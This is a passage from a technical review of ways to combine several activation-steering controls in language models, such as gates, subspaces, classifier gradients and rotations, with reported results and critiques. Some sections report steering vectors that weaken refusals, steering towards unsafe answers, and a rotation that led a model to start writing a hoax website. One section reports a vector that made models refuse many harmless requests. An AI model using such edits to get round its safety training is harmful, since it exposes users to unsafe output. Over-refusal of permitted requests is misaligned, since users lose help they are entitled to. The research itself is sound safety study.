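The rank correlation between cosine and transfer, which compares the order of the two lists and not the size of the gaps, was 0.290. It ranged from 0.214 to 0.372 across the four models. Raj recalculated it for all 5,040 ways of reassigning the seven behaviour labels. The reported p-value, about 1 in 5,040, means that only the true labels gave a correlation that high, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But when the plus and minus signs were ignored, the correlation between the size of the cosine and the size of the transfer was 0.042, no better than chance.

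A cosine therefore only weakly predicts which way another behaviour will move, and barely predicts how far. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the corrigibility vector is more likely to raise corrigibility than to lower it, but it will not reliably raise it more than a vector with a cosine of 0.1. A cosine near zero does not guarantee a small effect. The cosine also can't explain why steering one behaviour might affect a second more than steering the second affects the first, because it is the same in both directions.

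The layer made a clearer difference. The mean absolute transfer across all pairs was about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the models and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. In three of the four models, Raj also chose 42% most often as the best depth for steering a single behaviour. The layers that give the most control may therefore also be the ones where a vector most affects other behaviours.

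The experiment never applied two controls at once, so it measured b but not c in the formula above. It did not test for drowning out or for the effect of an unfamiliar state on later layers. The scores were also probabilities on two-choice questions, which cannot exceed 1. If a model already gives the matching answer a probability of 0.95, no vector can raise it by more than 0.05, however well the two directions line up. This limit could hide some of the link between the sizes of the cosine and the transfer.

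### When the vectors are nearly at right angles

Kang and colleagues applied several controls at once, using vectors for language, concision and fewer refusals that were nearly at right angles to one another. They made the vectors much as in CAA, but from activations at the end of the prompt, and scaled each to length 1. The language vectors came from comparing English text with text in each of nine other languages, and the concision vectors from comparing 540 prompts with and without a phrase such as "Be concise". Before scaling, the concision vectors stayed short in late layers while the other two kinds grew much longer, so the scaling may have helped stop the longer vectors from drowning out the concision vectors.

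To test the combinations, Kang and colleagues used 70 prompts for each condition and scored up to four things:

- language, by whether an automatic identifier was more than 95% sure that the answer was in the right one
- concision, by how much shorter the answer was than an unsteered one
- refusals, by how far another model judged the answer to a harmful request to be unsafe
- relevance, by a judge's score of 0, 1 or 2 for a coherent answer to the question

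They combined the scores with the harmonic mean and compared the result with a prompt that asked for the same attributes.

| Combination | Average result compared with prompting | Consistency across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Language and fewer refusals | Better in all four models | Good, except in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Language and concision | Generally worse | More varied |
| All three | Better in all four models | Most varied |

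Surprisingly, the method did better against prompting with three attributes than with two. The likely reason is that prompting performs poorly whenever refusals are part of the score. A safety-trained model often refuses a harmful request even when the prompt tells it not to, and Kang and colleagues report frequent refusals in the prompted answers. The three-attribute test also made it easy to score well on concision, because it compared every model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. A model that naturally writes less would have scored well without help from the vector.

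One of their successful examples has faults that the scores can miss. A user asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is. Llama 3.1 8B, steered towards German and concision, answered with a short fragment in faulty German, saying that vaccines prevent infection, illness and pain. It left out herd immunity. This can happen even when the vectors don't overlap, because a very short answer to a two-part question will usually omit one part.

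Kang and colleagues suggest that combining vectors may require them to be nearly at right angles. The strongest evidence, which they call preliminary, comes from Qwen2.5 32B. Adding the refusal vector to the language vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the languages whose vectors had the highest cosines with the refusal vector in late layers. But the drop may have come partly from a harder test, because the score for language alone used harmless prompts and two measures, while the combined score used harmful prompts and three.

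In these experiments, controls whose directions were nearly at right angles still affected each other, since language and concision combined less reliably than language and fewer refusals. The slight overlap between language and concision in late layers was larger for languages that need more tokens for the same text, so it may have more to do with length than with a shared direction for behaviour. The study also had no pair with a large cosine for comparison. Even random directions are nearly at right angles, so a cosine close to zero is expected for most pairs, whether they combine well or not.

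### Changes that nobody asked for

A control can have its intended effect and still change the model in other ways. *Steering Without Breaking* measures this interference as the average absolute change in untargeted attributes from their unsteered levels. If steering sentiment moves the sport score from 30% to 40% and the formality score from 55% to 35%, the interference is (10 + 20)/2 = 15 points. Interference reached 57 points in MDLM, a diffusion model with 124 million weights, when the researchers steered with the same strength at every step.

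Steering each attribute mainly while it was forming reduced the maximum interference to 33 points. In MDLM, half of the change in the topic features happened in the first 2% of the steps, while the sentiment features took 23% of the steps to reach the same point, so steering topic for the whole run mostly disturbed other attributes. Some interference is probably unavoidable, because positive writing tends to be more formal. The interference measure ignores the direction of a shift, so it can't separate harmless shifts from harmful ones.

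These researchers also measured the cosine similarity between attributes for 42 combinations of model, layer and attribute pair. The absolute value averaged 0.12 and was highest, at 0.73, for sentiment and formality in one layer of MDLM, where the two attributes shared 3 of the 20 features used for each. When the researchers left out shared features, the highest value in any combination was 0.15. They warn that attributes can still affect each other's scores at such low values, through later computation or natural correlations in text.

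Untargeted changes matter most when they affect safety. The *SteeringSafety* benchmark (2025) measures these changes, which it calls entanglement. An experimenter steers one safety behaviour and scores the model on all the others, across nine areas that include refusal, hallucination and bias. *SteeringSafety* reports that steering one safety behaviour routinely affects others. The benchmark also accepts controls that switch on only for some inputs, so experimenters can test whether these cause fewer side effects.

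Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether vectors with no obvious connection to refusal affect safety. They made CAA vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and coordination with other AIs, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. A judge counted how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. Steering usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points when the requests were plain, but with simple adversarial wording, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. The sycophancy and openness vectors generally raised it, so a health service that steered its assistant towards openness for a friendlier tone might also weaken its refusals.

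The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made Qwen models harder to misuse, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests. The models had become more likely to refuse in general, so their lower rate of unsafe answers was not necessarily an improvement. This tendency would be a serious fault in an assistant that people ask about medicines.

Geometry predicted these effects far better than it predicted the transfers in Raj's experiment. Li and colleagues computed each vector's cosine with a refusal direction and compared it with the change in unsafe answers per unit of steering strength. For the type of adversarial request with the clearest effects, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but only 0.15 in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. For plain requests and another type of adversarial request, it was between −0.78 and −0.99 in all six. Unsafe answers became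 more common with vectors that pointed away from refusal and rarer with vectors that pointed towards it.

The difference probably comes from how each study chose its directions. Li and colleagues picked theirs from many candidates because it controlled refusals well in a separate test. Raj compared ordinary CAA vectors for seven behaviours, and some of those vectors may represent their behaviour poorly. But each of Li and colleagues' correlations uses only nine vectors, which fell into two groups, one pointing towards refusal and one away from it. A clear difference between two groups can produce a high correlation even if the cosine predicts little within each group.

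Their results also show that a small cosine can matter. In Qwen2.5 32B, the fitted line for the same type of adversarial request had a slope of −193. A vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction would therefore add about 19 points to the rate of unsafe answers for each unit of strength, compared with a vector at right angles. Under adversarial wording, the slope was generally steeper in larger Qwen models, which Li and colleagues interpret as greater sensitivity. With plain requests, the slope showed no such trend and stayed between −20 and −29 at all four sizes.

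To test whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the change in unsafe answers, Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along that direction and steered again. The average change, ignoring sign, shrank by 15% to 25% in most cases. In Qwen2.5 14B, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points under one type of adversarial request. So the overlap contributes to the effect, but about four fifths of it remained. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed only one, or that later layers may rebuild the missing component. Engineers who remove this component from a vector should therefore still test the model's refusals.

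Li and colleagues also argue that steering did not simply damage the models, because scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, typically changed by less than 5%. Most of their results fit this, but the largest changes on MMLU were 8.5 points for Llama 2 7B and 12.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Steering lowered all six of Llama 2's MMLU scores and raised most of Qwen2.5 7B's.

Some of the stable scores are also weak evidence that steering preserves capability. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% on MMLU with and without steering, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had no measurable ability to lose on that test. Each Qwen model's TriviaQA score was the same to the first decimal place under every vector and strength, which suggests that the steering hardly affected those answers.

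## Applying each control only where it is needed

At constant strength, the caution vector is added at every token of an answer about ibuprofen, including the commas. Most of these additions probably do little for caution, but they still disturb the residual stream and can interfere with the concision vector at the same token. An engineer can try to avoid this by applying a control to fewer tokens, inputs, layers or parts of a layer. If caution and concision each act on an independently chosen tenth of the tokens, both act on only one token in a hundred on average.

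A gate is a rule or small trained function that sets a control's strength separately for each token or input. With one gate per attribute, the sum of vectors becomes

h′ = h + Σ gₖ(h)vₖ

where gₖ(h) replaces the constant αₖ. Some gates are fixed rules, such as "add the vector only when a certain score falls below zero". Others have weights of their own, which an engineer trains on examples while the model stays frozen.

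A gate protects capability only by skipping tokens that don't need the control. Suppose capability loss grows with the square of the control's strength, as Wolf and colleagues argue. If the same total strength is concentrated on a fifth of the tokens, the control is five times as strong at each one and the loss there is 25 times as large, so the total loss is five times as large. The engineer therefore has to find tokens where the control produces most of its effect at ordinary strength.

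### Resetting the strength at every token

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, looked for those tokens in Mistral 7B. They made a separate vector for each position in the answer, using prompts that contained four example answers with or without the attribute. They added these vectors to the outputs of all the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They compared three schedules: steering only the first token, steering every token equally, and starting strong and weakening steadily to zero.

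Steering only the first token usually failed. In one test, the vector pushed towards Italian while the model answered an English question asking for two types of desert biome. The model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering kept the answer in Italian, but at a strength of 4 the words no longer made sense. The declining schedule kept the attribute with less damage to fluency, although the best starting strength varied. A strength of 1 was enough for Italian, French and Spanish, but Chinese needed more.

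Their own method, Dynamic Activation Composition, works out the strength from the model's predictions. It repeats four steps for each attribute at every new token:

1. Run the model once without steering and once with the attribute's vector at a strength of 2.
2. From each run, keep the likeliest next tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, such as 50%. Pool the two lists and rescale both sets of probabilities over the pool.
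3. Compute the KL divergence between the two sets.
4. Use the divergence as the attribute's strength for this token, with a maximum of 2.

Suppose the answer has not started and the pool contains only "Two" and "Due". If their probabilities are 99% and 1% without steering and 5% and 95% with it, the divergence is 2.9, so the control acts at its maximum strength of 2. Once the answer reads "Due tipi di", the next word will be Italian with or without steering. If one run gives the two likeliest words 90% and 10% and the other gives them 95% and 5%, the strength falls to 0.02. Treating one unit of divergence as one unit of strength seems to be for convenience, since the two have no natural connection.

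Scalena and colleagues tested combinations by steering towards another language together with either informal style or unsafe answers. The steering strength generally fell sharply after the first few tokens. Language steering weakened once the model had written a few complete words in the new language, and steering towards unsafe answers weakened once the answer began to comply with the request. Strong steering was therefore needed only at the start of an answer, but for more than one token.

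In most combinations, the dynamic method gave the best balance between the attributes and fluency. The other schedules, at their best strengths, also produced both attributes with little loss of fluency, so the advantage over a well-tuned constant strength may be modest. A clearer benefit is that the dynamic method doesn't require tuning a strength for each attribute. Putting example answers in the prompt worked less well than steering, because the model mostly answered in the right language but without the informal or unsafe content.

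The fluency measure is questionable because it partly measures similarity to a particular answer. It is based on how well the steered model predicts the answer that the same model wrote when given examples in its prompt. Lower scores are better, yet on the desert question the setting that produced nonsensical Italian scored 5.09, while the setting that produced fluent English scored 26.75.

Language also suits this method unusually well, because a model that has written a few Italian words tends to continue in Italian. A concise opening does not ensure a concise answer, since the answer also has to end early. If every attribute needs its strongest steering in the first few tokens, the controls still overlap where they are strongest. The formula compares each attribute with the unsteered model, so it does not account for the other controls.

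### Learning which tokens to correct

MAT-Steer, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced, trains the steering vectors and their gates together. Each gate has the form

gₖ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wₖ·a + bₖ)))

Here a is the output of the attention block at one layer, and training sets wₖ and bₖ. The gate's value lies between 0 and 1. A caution gate, for example, might give 0.9 at "ibuprofen" and 0.05 at "the". Unlike CAA, MAT-Steer edits activations at the tokens of the user's question, not at those of the answer. It then rescales each edited activation to its original length, so only the direction changes.

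Training requires good and bad examples of each attribute, but they need not come in pairs. Its main objective is alignment, which means making the edited activations from bad examples resemble those from good ones. Matching the averages would not be enough. A set of activations at 0 and a set split evenly between −1 and 1 have the same average, but they are clearly different. MAT-Steer therefore uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares individual activations with a similarity score:

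k(x, y) = e^(−|x − y|²/2σ²)

discrepancy = (average k within the good set) + (average k within the edited set) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

The similarity is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The discrepancy is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. With σ = 1, the discrepancy is about 0.35 for the two sets above.

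Three penalties are added to this objective:

- The preservation penalty is the square of each gate's value on good examples, so that the control leaves them alone.
- The sparsity penalty is each gate's value on bad examples, so that few controls act on any one token.
- The orthogonality penalty is the squared cosine similarity between each pair of vectors, which pushes them towards right angles.

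Nguyen and colleagues intend the sparsity penalty to switch most gates off. But this kind of gate never reaches exactly zero, so every vector still acts slightly on every token.

The MAT-Steer paper trained one set of controls for truthfulness, toxicity and social bias, and tested each attribute on its own multiple-choice dataset (TruthfulQA, Toxigen and BBQ). The table compares MAT-Steer with ITI, an earlier method that pushes every token equally, and with LITO, the steering method with the closest overall results.

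| Model and method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
| ITI | 52.68 | 52.55 | 53.45 |
| LITO | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 54.06 | 52.27 | 56.71 |
| ITI | 58.09 | 58.15 | 59.74 |
| LITO | 62.37 | 58.29 | 60.34 |
| MAT-Steer | 64.36 | 60.41 | 62.59 |

For written answers, Nguyen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They sampled 500 good and 500 bad examples of each attribute, and GPT-4 scored the steered answers on all five. MAT-Steer had the higher average score in 71.56% of comparisons with ITI and 55.82% of those with LITO. These results don't establish how often one answer had all the intended attributes, because an average can rise while one attribute gets worse, and each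 multiple-choice dataset tests a single attribute.

They also tested the parts of the method separately on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B. Alignment alone scored 53.82. Adding a single penalty raised the score to 56.73 for sparsity, 55.48 for preservation and 54.37 for orthogonality. The complete method scored 61.94, or 59.88 without the rescaling. Limiting where the controls acted therefore helped more than separating their directions. But this comparison may undervalue orthogonality, which should matter most when several attributes count at once, because TruthfulQA measures only truthfulness.

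There is little evidence about the effect on unrelated abilities. To check fluency, Nguyen and colleagues counted how often a written answer to a TruthfulQA question was closer in wording to a correct reference answer than to an incorrect one. MAT-Steer scored 45.97 and ITI 41.58, but this metric measures truthfulness more than fluency or general ability.

### Training the gates together

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep the steering vectors fixed and train only the gates. The vectors are differences between averages, as in CAA, scaled to length 1. Every layer has its own gate for each attribute, in a form that they take from earlier work by Hsu and colleagues:

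gₖ(h) = wₖ·h + bₖ

This gate has no maximum, and it can be negative, which makes the control push away from its attribute. Training adjusts the gates over 32 steps so that the steered model better predicts 60 example answers. Without a penalty, the gates may shrink towards zero, so training adds one that pulls them towards the constant strength that works best for that model.

Gates trained in this way worked well for single attributes. Across 23 attributes and nine models with 2 to 14 billion weights, they scored an average of 84.1 out of 100, compared with 74.8 for constant strengths. Informal style was an exception, with the gates scoring 15.4 and constant strengths 48.1.

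These gates can interfere with each other when combined, because each one calculates its strength from h after other controls have changed it. If a concision control adds βu to the stream, the caution gate's output changes by β(w·u), where w belongs to the caution gate. A typical strength in the Llama models is about 0.5. Suppose that w·u is 0.1 and that the concision control adds 0.5u at each of ten layers. Ignoring how the layers in between respond, the caution gate's output drifts by 0.5, which would double its strength or cancel it, depending on the sign. Putting the two steering vectors at right angles does not prevent the drift, because w is not the caution vector. Hoppe and colleagues ran into a similar problem with vectors at separate layers.

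Gurgurov and colleagues solve this by training each gate separately, then fine-tuning the gates together with all the controls switched on, so that each gate learns from the activations it will receive in use. A sequential version freezes one gate and retrains the other.

To test this, they paired each of nine languages with 14 behaviours (seven attributes, each pushed in both directions). They scored each of the 126 pairs by the harmonic mean of the attribute scores and, for most attributes, relevance to the question.

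| Method | Average of all pairs | Japanese | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 | 42.3 | 26.5 | 70.6 |
| Gates trained singly | 64.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 71.2 |
| One gate frozen, the other retrained | 78.3 | 74.9 | 74.2 | 81.8 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 | 80.4 | 79.7 | 82.5 |

Joint training raised the average by 17.7 points, almost to the level the gates reached with single attributes. The two averages cover different tests, but they suggest joint training removed much of the interference.

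In Llama 3.1 8B, the average product of the two gates' strengths, ignoring sign, rose from 0.080 to 0.459, so the gates acted strongly at the same places more often than before. They had the same sign at only 39% of positions, down from 71%. When the signs differ, one control is pushing against its own attribute at that layer and token, perhaps to correct an excess from elsewhere. For these pairs, coordinating the two strengths evidently mattered more than reducing how often the controls overlapped.

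The gates also preserved more general ability than constant strengths did. On four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two controls at constant strength. Guessing would score a little over 30%.

The constant controls were a weak baseline, however, because they acted at every layer, whereas CAA normally acts at one. If the vectors in successive layers all pointed the same way, adding 0.5 at each of 32 layers would total 16, which exceeds the residual stream's typical length of under 12 in those models. A constant control at one or two well-chosen layers might have lost much less.

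Some of the improvement from joint training may also come from extra training rather than from solving interference. For most behaviours, the example answers came from a larger model, Qwen3 30B, and joint training gave the gates more practice at imitating it. The gates also did worse outside their training conditions. When users wrote in one of seven languages absent from training, the jointly trained gates averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for prompting.

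Joint gates are specific to one combination of controls, so they lose some of the convenience of separate controls. Ten attributes form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, and each combination would need its own short training run. A gate that needs no training, such as the one ORBIT applies at each token, avoids these runs.

Gurgurov and colleagues also tried to reproduce MAT-Steer, but found its objectives hard to balance, and the second attribute often had little visible effect. They caution that this does not show MAT-Steer is ineffective in general.

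### Steering a few attention heads

A control can also act on a smaller part of the model, such as a few attention heads. *Steering at the Source* proposes that steering the residual stream harms coherence because the stream mixes information from every earlier layer, so a vector built from it carries noise unrelated to the attribute. If so, steering the heads where the attribute first appears should harm coherence less.

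To find those heads, the researchers computed a difference vector for each head's output and took its dot product with the difference vector for the whole attention block. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, the same three heads in one layer stood out for all six traits tested: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness. As a check, the researchers prompted Qwen to show a trait and then set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. The trait weakened sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

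They then compared five places to steer by the highest average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for steering the residual stream after the layer's attention block and 17.8 for steering it after the feed-forward block. Each model had 12 tests, each of which either strengthened or suppressed a trait. Steering the three heads did best in 11 tests for Qwen and 9 for Llama. In Llama, steering the stream after the attention block worked better for strengthening evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

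General benchmarks did not detect most of the damage that this method is meant to prevent. Steering the residual stream changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that made the written answers incoherent. Instruction-following scores fell, but only after coherence had collapsed.

Sharing three heads could be a disadvantage when controls are combined. In Llama 3.1 8B, three heads produce 384 numbers per token, whereas the residual stream has 4,096, so fewer steering vectors can be at right angles to one another. Steering humour and sycophancy together through the same heads might disturb the rest of the model less but cause more interference between the two traits. The main experiments did not test this, because they steered one trait at a time. Larger models may have room for more such vectors, since the researchers found such heads spread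 over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B.

### When a gate fires on the wrong tokens

The benefit of a gate depends on whether it applies the control to the right tokens. Herbster and colleagues used a fixed rule meant to correct only dishonest tokens, and it worked in one model but not in another.

They collected honest and dishonest answers to 50 scenarios in which a user asks the model about a mistake it made earlier. A simple classifier then found the direction v̂, of length 1, that best separated the two groups, and a threshold m between them. While the model runs, the rule computes ρ = v̂·h at each token and acts only if ρ is below m. They tried two corrections:

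- The target correction moves ρ to a fixed value s that is typical of honest answers.
- The mirror correction adds 2α(m − ρ), which at α = 1 reflects ρ to the same distance on the other side of the threshold.

The difference between the target and mirror corrections matters most near the threshold. With m = 0, s = 3 and α = 1, a clearly dishonest token at ρ = −4 moves by 7 under the target correction and by 8 under the mirror correction. A token at ρ = −0.2 moves by 3.2 under the target correction but only 0.4 under the mirror correction.

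In Llama 3.3 70B, tokens from ordinary prompts, such as MMLU questions, were near or below the honesty threshold. The target correction therefore pushed many neutral tokens all the way to s, and the model lost general ability. The same correction preserved ability in Qwen3.6 27B, and in Llama when the attribute was compassion. The mirror correction uses the same threshold, so it must also have changed neutral tokens unnecessarily, but it preserved ability best of all the methods because it barely moved tokens near the threshold. Adding a constant vector to every token reduced ability most, lowering MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores.

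The trade-off is that the mirror correction improved honesty less than the target correction did. On MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, Llama scored 53.6% without steering, 75.5% with the mirror correction and 81.2% with the target correction. The mirror correction also caused the least repetition in conversations of several turns. An operator who can't be sure where neutral text will fall would probably do better with it, since its mistakes are smaller.

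The classifier probably misfired because it was trained only on honest and dishonest answers. Any threshold between those groups puts neutral text on one side or the other, and nothing in the training favoured the harmless side. MAT-Steer and the contextual gates could have the same weakness. MAT-Steer's preservation penalty covers good examples of the attribute, and the contextual gates are trained on answers that show the attribute, so neither method has a term that keeps a gate closed on unrelated text.

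Misfires would also accumulate as an operator adds controls. If each of five gates wrongly acts on 20% of neutral tokens, independently of the others, 67% of neutral tokens receive at least one needless correction. Before combining gates, an engineer can check for this by running each one on ordinary text and recording how often it acts and how far it moves the activations.

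## Replacing the sum with rotations, subspaces or classifier gradients

A gate changes how strongly a control acts, but two open gates at the same token still add two fixed vectors. Some researchers have replaced the addition itself. Adding a fixed vector assumes that an attribute has the same direction at every activation, whereas K-Steering computes a new direction for each activation. Addition also assumes that one direction per attribute is enough, while MSRS gives an attribute several directions and lets attributes share some of them. Addition usually makes the activation longer too, and ORBIT rotates the activation instead, which is meant to avoid this.

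### Following a classifier's gradient

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) replace the separate steering vectors with one small classifier. It takes an activation from one layer and gives a logit for each attribute. It has two hidden layers of 256 units, and it learns from activations recorded at the last token of labelled examples, in 30 passes over the data. While the language model writes, a script runs the classifier on the current activation a and computes a loss:

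L(a) = (average logit of the unwanted attributes) − (average logit of the wanted ones)

The gradient ∇L(a) is a vector pointing in the direction in which L rises fastest. The control takes a step the opposite way:

a′ = a − α∇L(a)

The health service would list "cautious" and "concise" as wanted attributes, and could list "casual" as unwanted in the same formula.

The classifier's hidden units switch on and off depending on the activation a, so the gradient can change direction with a. The push towards caution can therefore have one direction in an answer about ibuprofen and another in an answer about contracts. If the classifier were linear, each logit would be w·a + b and its gradient would be w for every activation, so the method would add an average of fixed vectors.

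Even so, a single step combines attributes much as addition does. The gradient of an average is the average of the attributes' gradients, so opposed gradients still partly cancel. Repeated steps can adjust for this conflict because the script recomputes the gradient after each one. For one pair of debate styles, Oozeer and colleagues found that results kept improving over ten steps at low strengths, but the text soon became incoherent at high strengths. Their main tests used one step.

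For those tests they needed questions whose answers could each show several attributes at once, so they had GPT-4o-mini write two sets. ToneBank has 1,184 everyday questions, each suited to any of six tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual, concise and helpful). DebateMix has 978 debate questions and ten rhetorical styles, such as arguing by analogy or shifting the burden of proof.

K-Steering was compared with the mean of CAA vectors. For every combination of attributes, a binary search looked for the highest strength at which a judge still found nearly all of 20 sample answers coherent. A second classifier, trained on separate activations from the model's last layer, then scored the result. The table shows how much the average probability of the wanted attributes rose, with K-Steering first and CAA second.

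| Attributes | ToneBank, OLMo 2 7B | ToneBank, Llama 3.2 3B | ToneBank, Mistral 7B | DebateMix, OLMo 2 7B | DebateMix, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.46 / 0.24 | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.08 |

K-Steering did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Much of the steep fall from one attribute to three comes from how the scores are calculated rather than from a loss of control. The classifier's probabilities for all the tones add up to 1, so three tones can average at most 0.33. With six tones, the average can rise by at most 0.83 for one attribute, 0.33 for two and 0.17 for three. In OLMo, K-Steering therefore achieved 44%, 63% and 54% of the maximum possible rise for one, two and three attributes.

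The scoring may favour K-Steering, because the classifier that scores the result has the same design as the one that steers. To check this, Oozeer and colleagues took the combination with the largest gap between the two methods in each of the 15 settings and had GPT-4o-mini judge which method showed the attributes more strongly. Its judgements matched the classifier's in 10 settings, but in only two of the five with three attributes. Random guessing between the two methods would produce 10 or more matches out of 15 about 15% of the time.

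The advantage also disappeared when both methods acted at every layer. On six pairs of debate styles, where the goal was to increase one style and avoid the other, each method won on two pairs and they tied on the other two. The number of layers a method acts on may therefore matter as much as the nonlinear classifier.

There is little evidence about how these methods affect capability. On 171 MMLU questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 57.3% without steering and between 52.8% and 55.5% with CAA. With K-Steering, it averaged 57.3% whether one, two or three attributes were steered, so the steering may hardly have affected those answers.

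### Giving attributes shared and separate subspaces

A subspace is the set of all points that one can reach by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. Two directions that are not parallel give a plane, for example. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each attribute a subspace of its own and add one that all the attributes share. Their method, MSRS, finds these with singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a table of vectors into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. It has three steps:

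1. Average the activations for each attribute's examples and apply SVD to the averages. Keep the top directions that together make up at least 60% of the total. These form the shared subspace.
2. Take the first attribute's individual activations, remove the part that lies in the shared subspace, and apply SVD to the rest. The top directions form that attribute's own subspace.
3. Do the same for each further attribute, also removing the subspaces of the attributes before it.

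An attribute whose examples vary in many ways gets more directions than a simple one. The directions become the rows of a matrix R, and training then adjusts R together with the other parts of the formula:

h′ = h + Rᵀ[m(h) × (Wh + b − Rh)]

Rh gives the coordinates of h along the directions, and Wh + b gives their target values. The mask m(h) holds one gate between 0 and 1 for each direction, and × multiplies entry by entry. A coordinate of 2 with a target of 5 and a gate of 0.5 moves to 3.5. Without the mask, this is the formula of ReFT, an earlier method that trains small edits to activations.

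Training makes the steered model better at predicting the example answers. One penalty limits the mask's use of subspaces that belong to other attributes, and another keeps R close to the directions from the SVD.

The SVD step has two possible weaknesses. It uses average activations rather than differences between examples with and without an attribute, so the shared subspace may partly represent features common to all text. The order of the attributes also matters, because each attribute is assigned only directions that earlier ones have not taken.

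Jiang and colleagues tested pairs of attributes that tend to trade off, such as truthfulness and lack of bias, or following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. CS-ReFT is a version of ReFT that splits the space equally among attributes.

| Method | TruthfulQA | BBQ (social bias) | AlpacaEval wins | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
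| Unsteered | 27.5 | 60.8 | 12 | 49.1 |
| CAA | 28.4 | 62.9 | 29 | 49.3 |
| ITI | 36.5 | 61.2 | 23 | 28.0 |
| MAT-Steer | 29.3 | 62.2 | 14 | 42.0 |
| CS-ReFT | 34.8 | 64.1 | 21 | 51.4 |
| MSRS | 34.9 | 64.5 | 36 | 52.9 |

ITI did best on truthfulness but made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests. MSRS improved all four scores, but its lead over CS-ReFT on the first two is too small to mean much, since BBQ scores varied by about a point between runs.

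The clearest support for separate subspaces comes from comparing MSRS with a version that trained all the attributes in one undivided space. MSRS won 36% of AlpacaEval comparisons and refused 52.9% of harmful requests, while the undivided version won 30% and refused 45.1%. Both had the same BBQ score.

Most of the benefit disappeared with more attributes. The AlpacaEval win rate was 35% to 37% with one to three attributes, 14% with seven and 8% with ten, which is below the unsteered rate. The average TruthfulQA score fell from 43.5 with one attribute to 36.9 with ten, almost back to the unsteered 36.6.

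Jiang and colleagues report that MSRS preserved or improved general ability, with Llama 3 8B's MMLU score rising from 65.5% to 65.7%. Their breakdown by subject is hard to reconcile with this, because it shows the maths score rising from 43.0% to 56.7%. The steered Llama's scores in all 17 subject groups are also within 0.3 points of the steered Qwen2 7B's. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely, so the steered Llama row is probably a mistake.

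### Turning the activation

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue that an activation's direction matters more than its length because each block rescales the residual stream before processing it, so a control should set an angle. This also avoids a practical problem with α, which needs a different value at each layer because activations grow longer through the model.

Their method chooses a plane that contains the attribute's direction and a second direction at right angles to it. It then rotates the part of the activation that lies in this plane and leaves the rest alone. In the matrix form that *Selective Steering* (2026) gives, a rotation by an angle φ changes the coordinates (x, y) to

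(x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

Suppose an activation has coordinate −3 along the caution direction and 4 along the second direction, and the part outside the plane has length 12. The part in the plane then has length 5, and the whole activation has length 13. For a clockwise turn of 127°, cos φ is −0.6 and sin φ is −0.8, so the new coordinates are (1.8 + 3.2, 2.4 − 2.4), or (5, 0). The part in the plane now points along the caution direction, and the whole activation still has length 13.

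Adding 8 along the caution direction would also bring that coordinate to 5, but it would lengthen the activation to 13.6. The rotation avoids this increase by reducing the second coordinate from 4 to 0. It also moves the activation slightly further, by 8.9 instead of 8.

Vu and Nguyen treat earlier controls as special cases of rotation. Adding a direction turns the activation part of the way towards it, and removing a direction always leaves the activation at 90° to it. When they asked Qwen2.5 7B to create a hoax website, the model's compliance rose and then fell as the angle increased. It refused at 20°, offered only a fictional description at 100°, began to write the hoax at 200°, and offered to help inform people about misinformation instead at 300°.

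### One rotation for several attributes

Rotating for one attribute and then for another can partly undo the first rotation. ORBIT, from Ghasemi and colleagues, performs one rotation for all the attributes:

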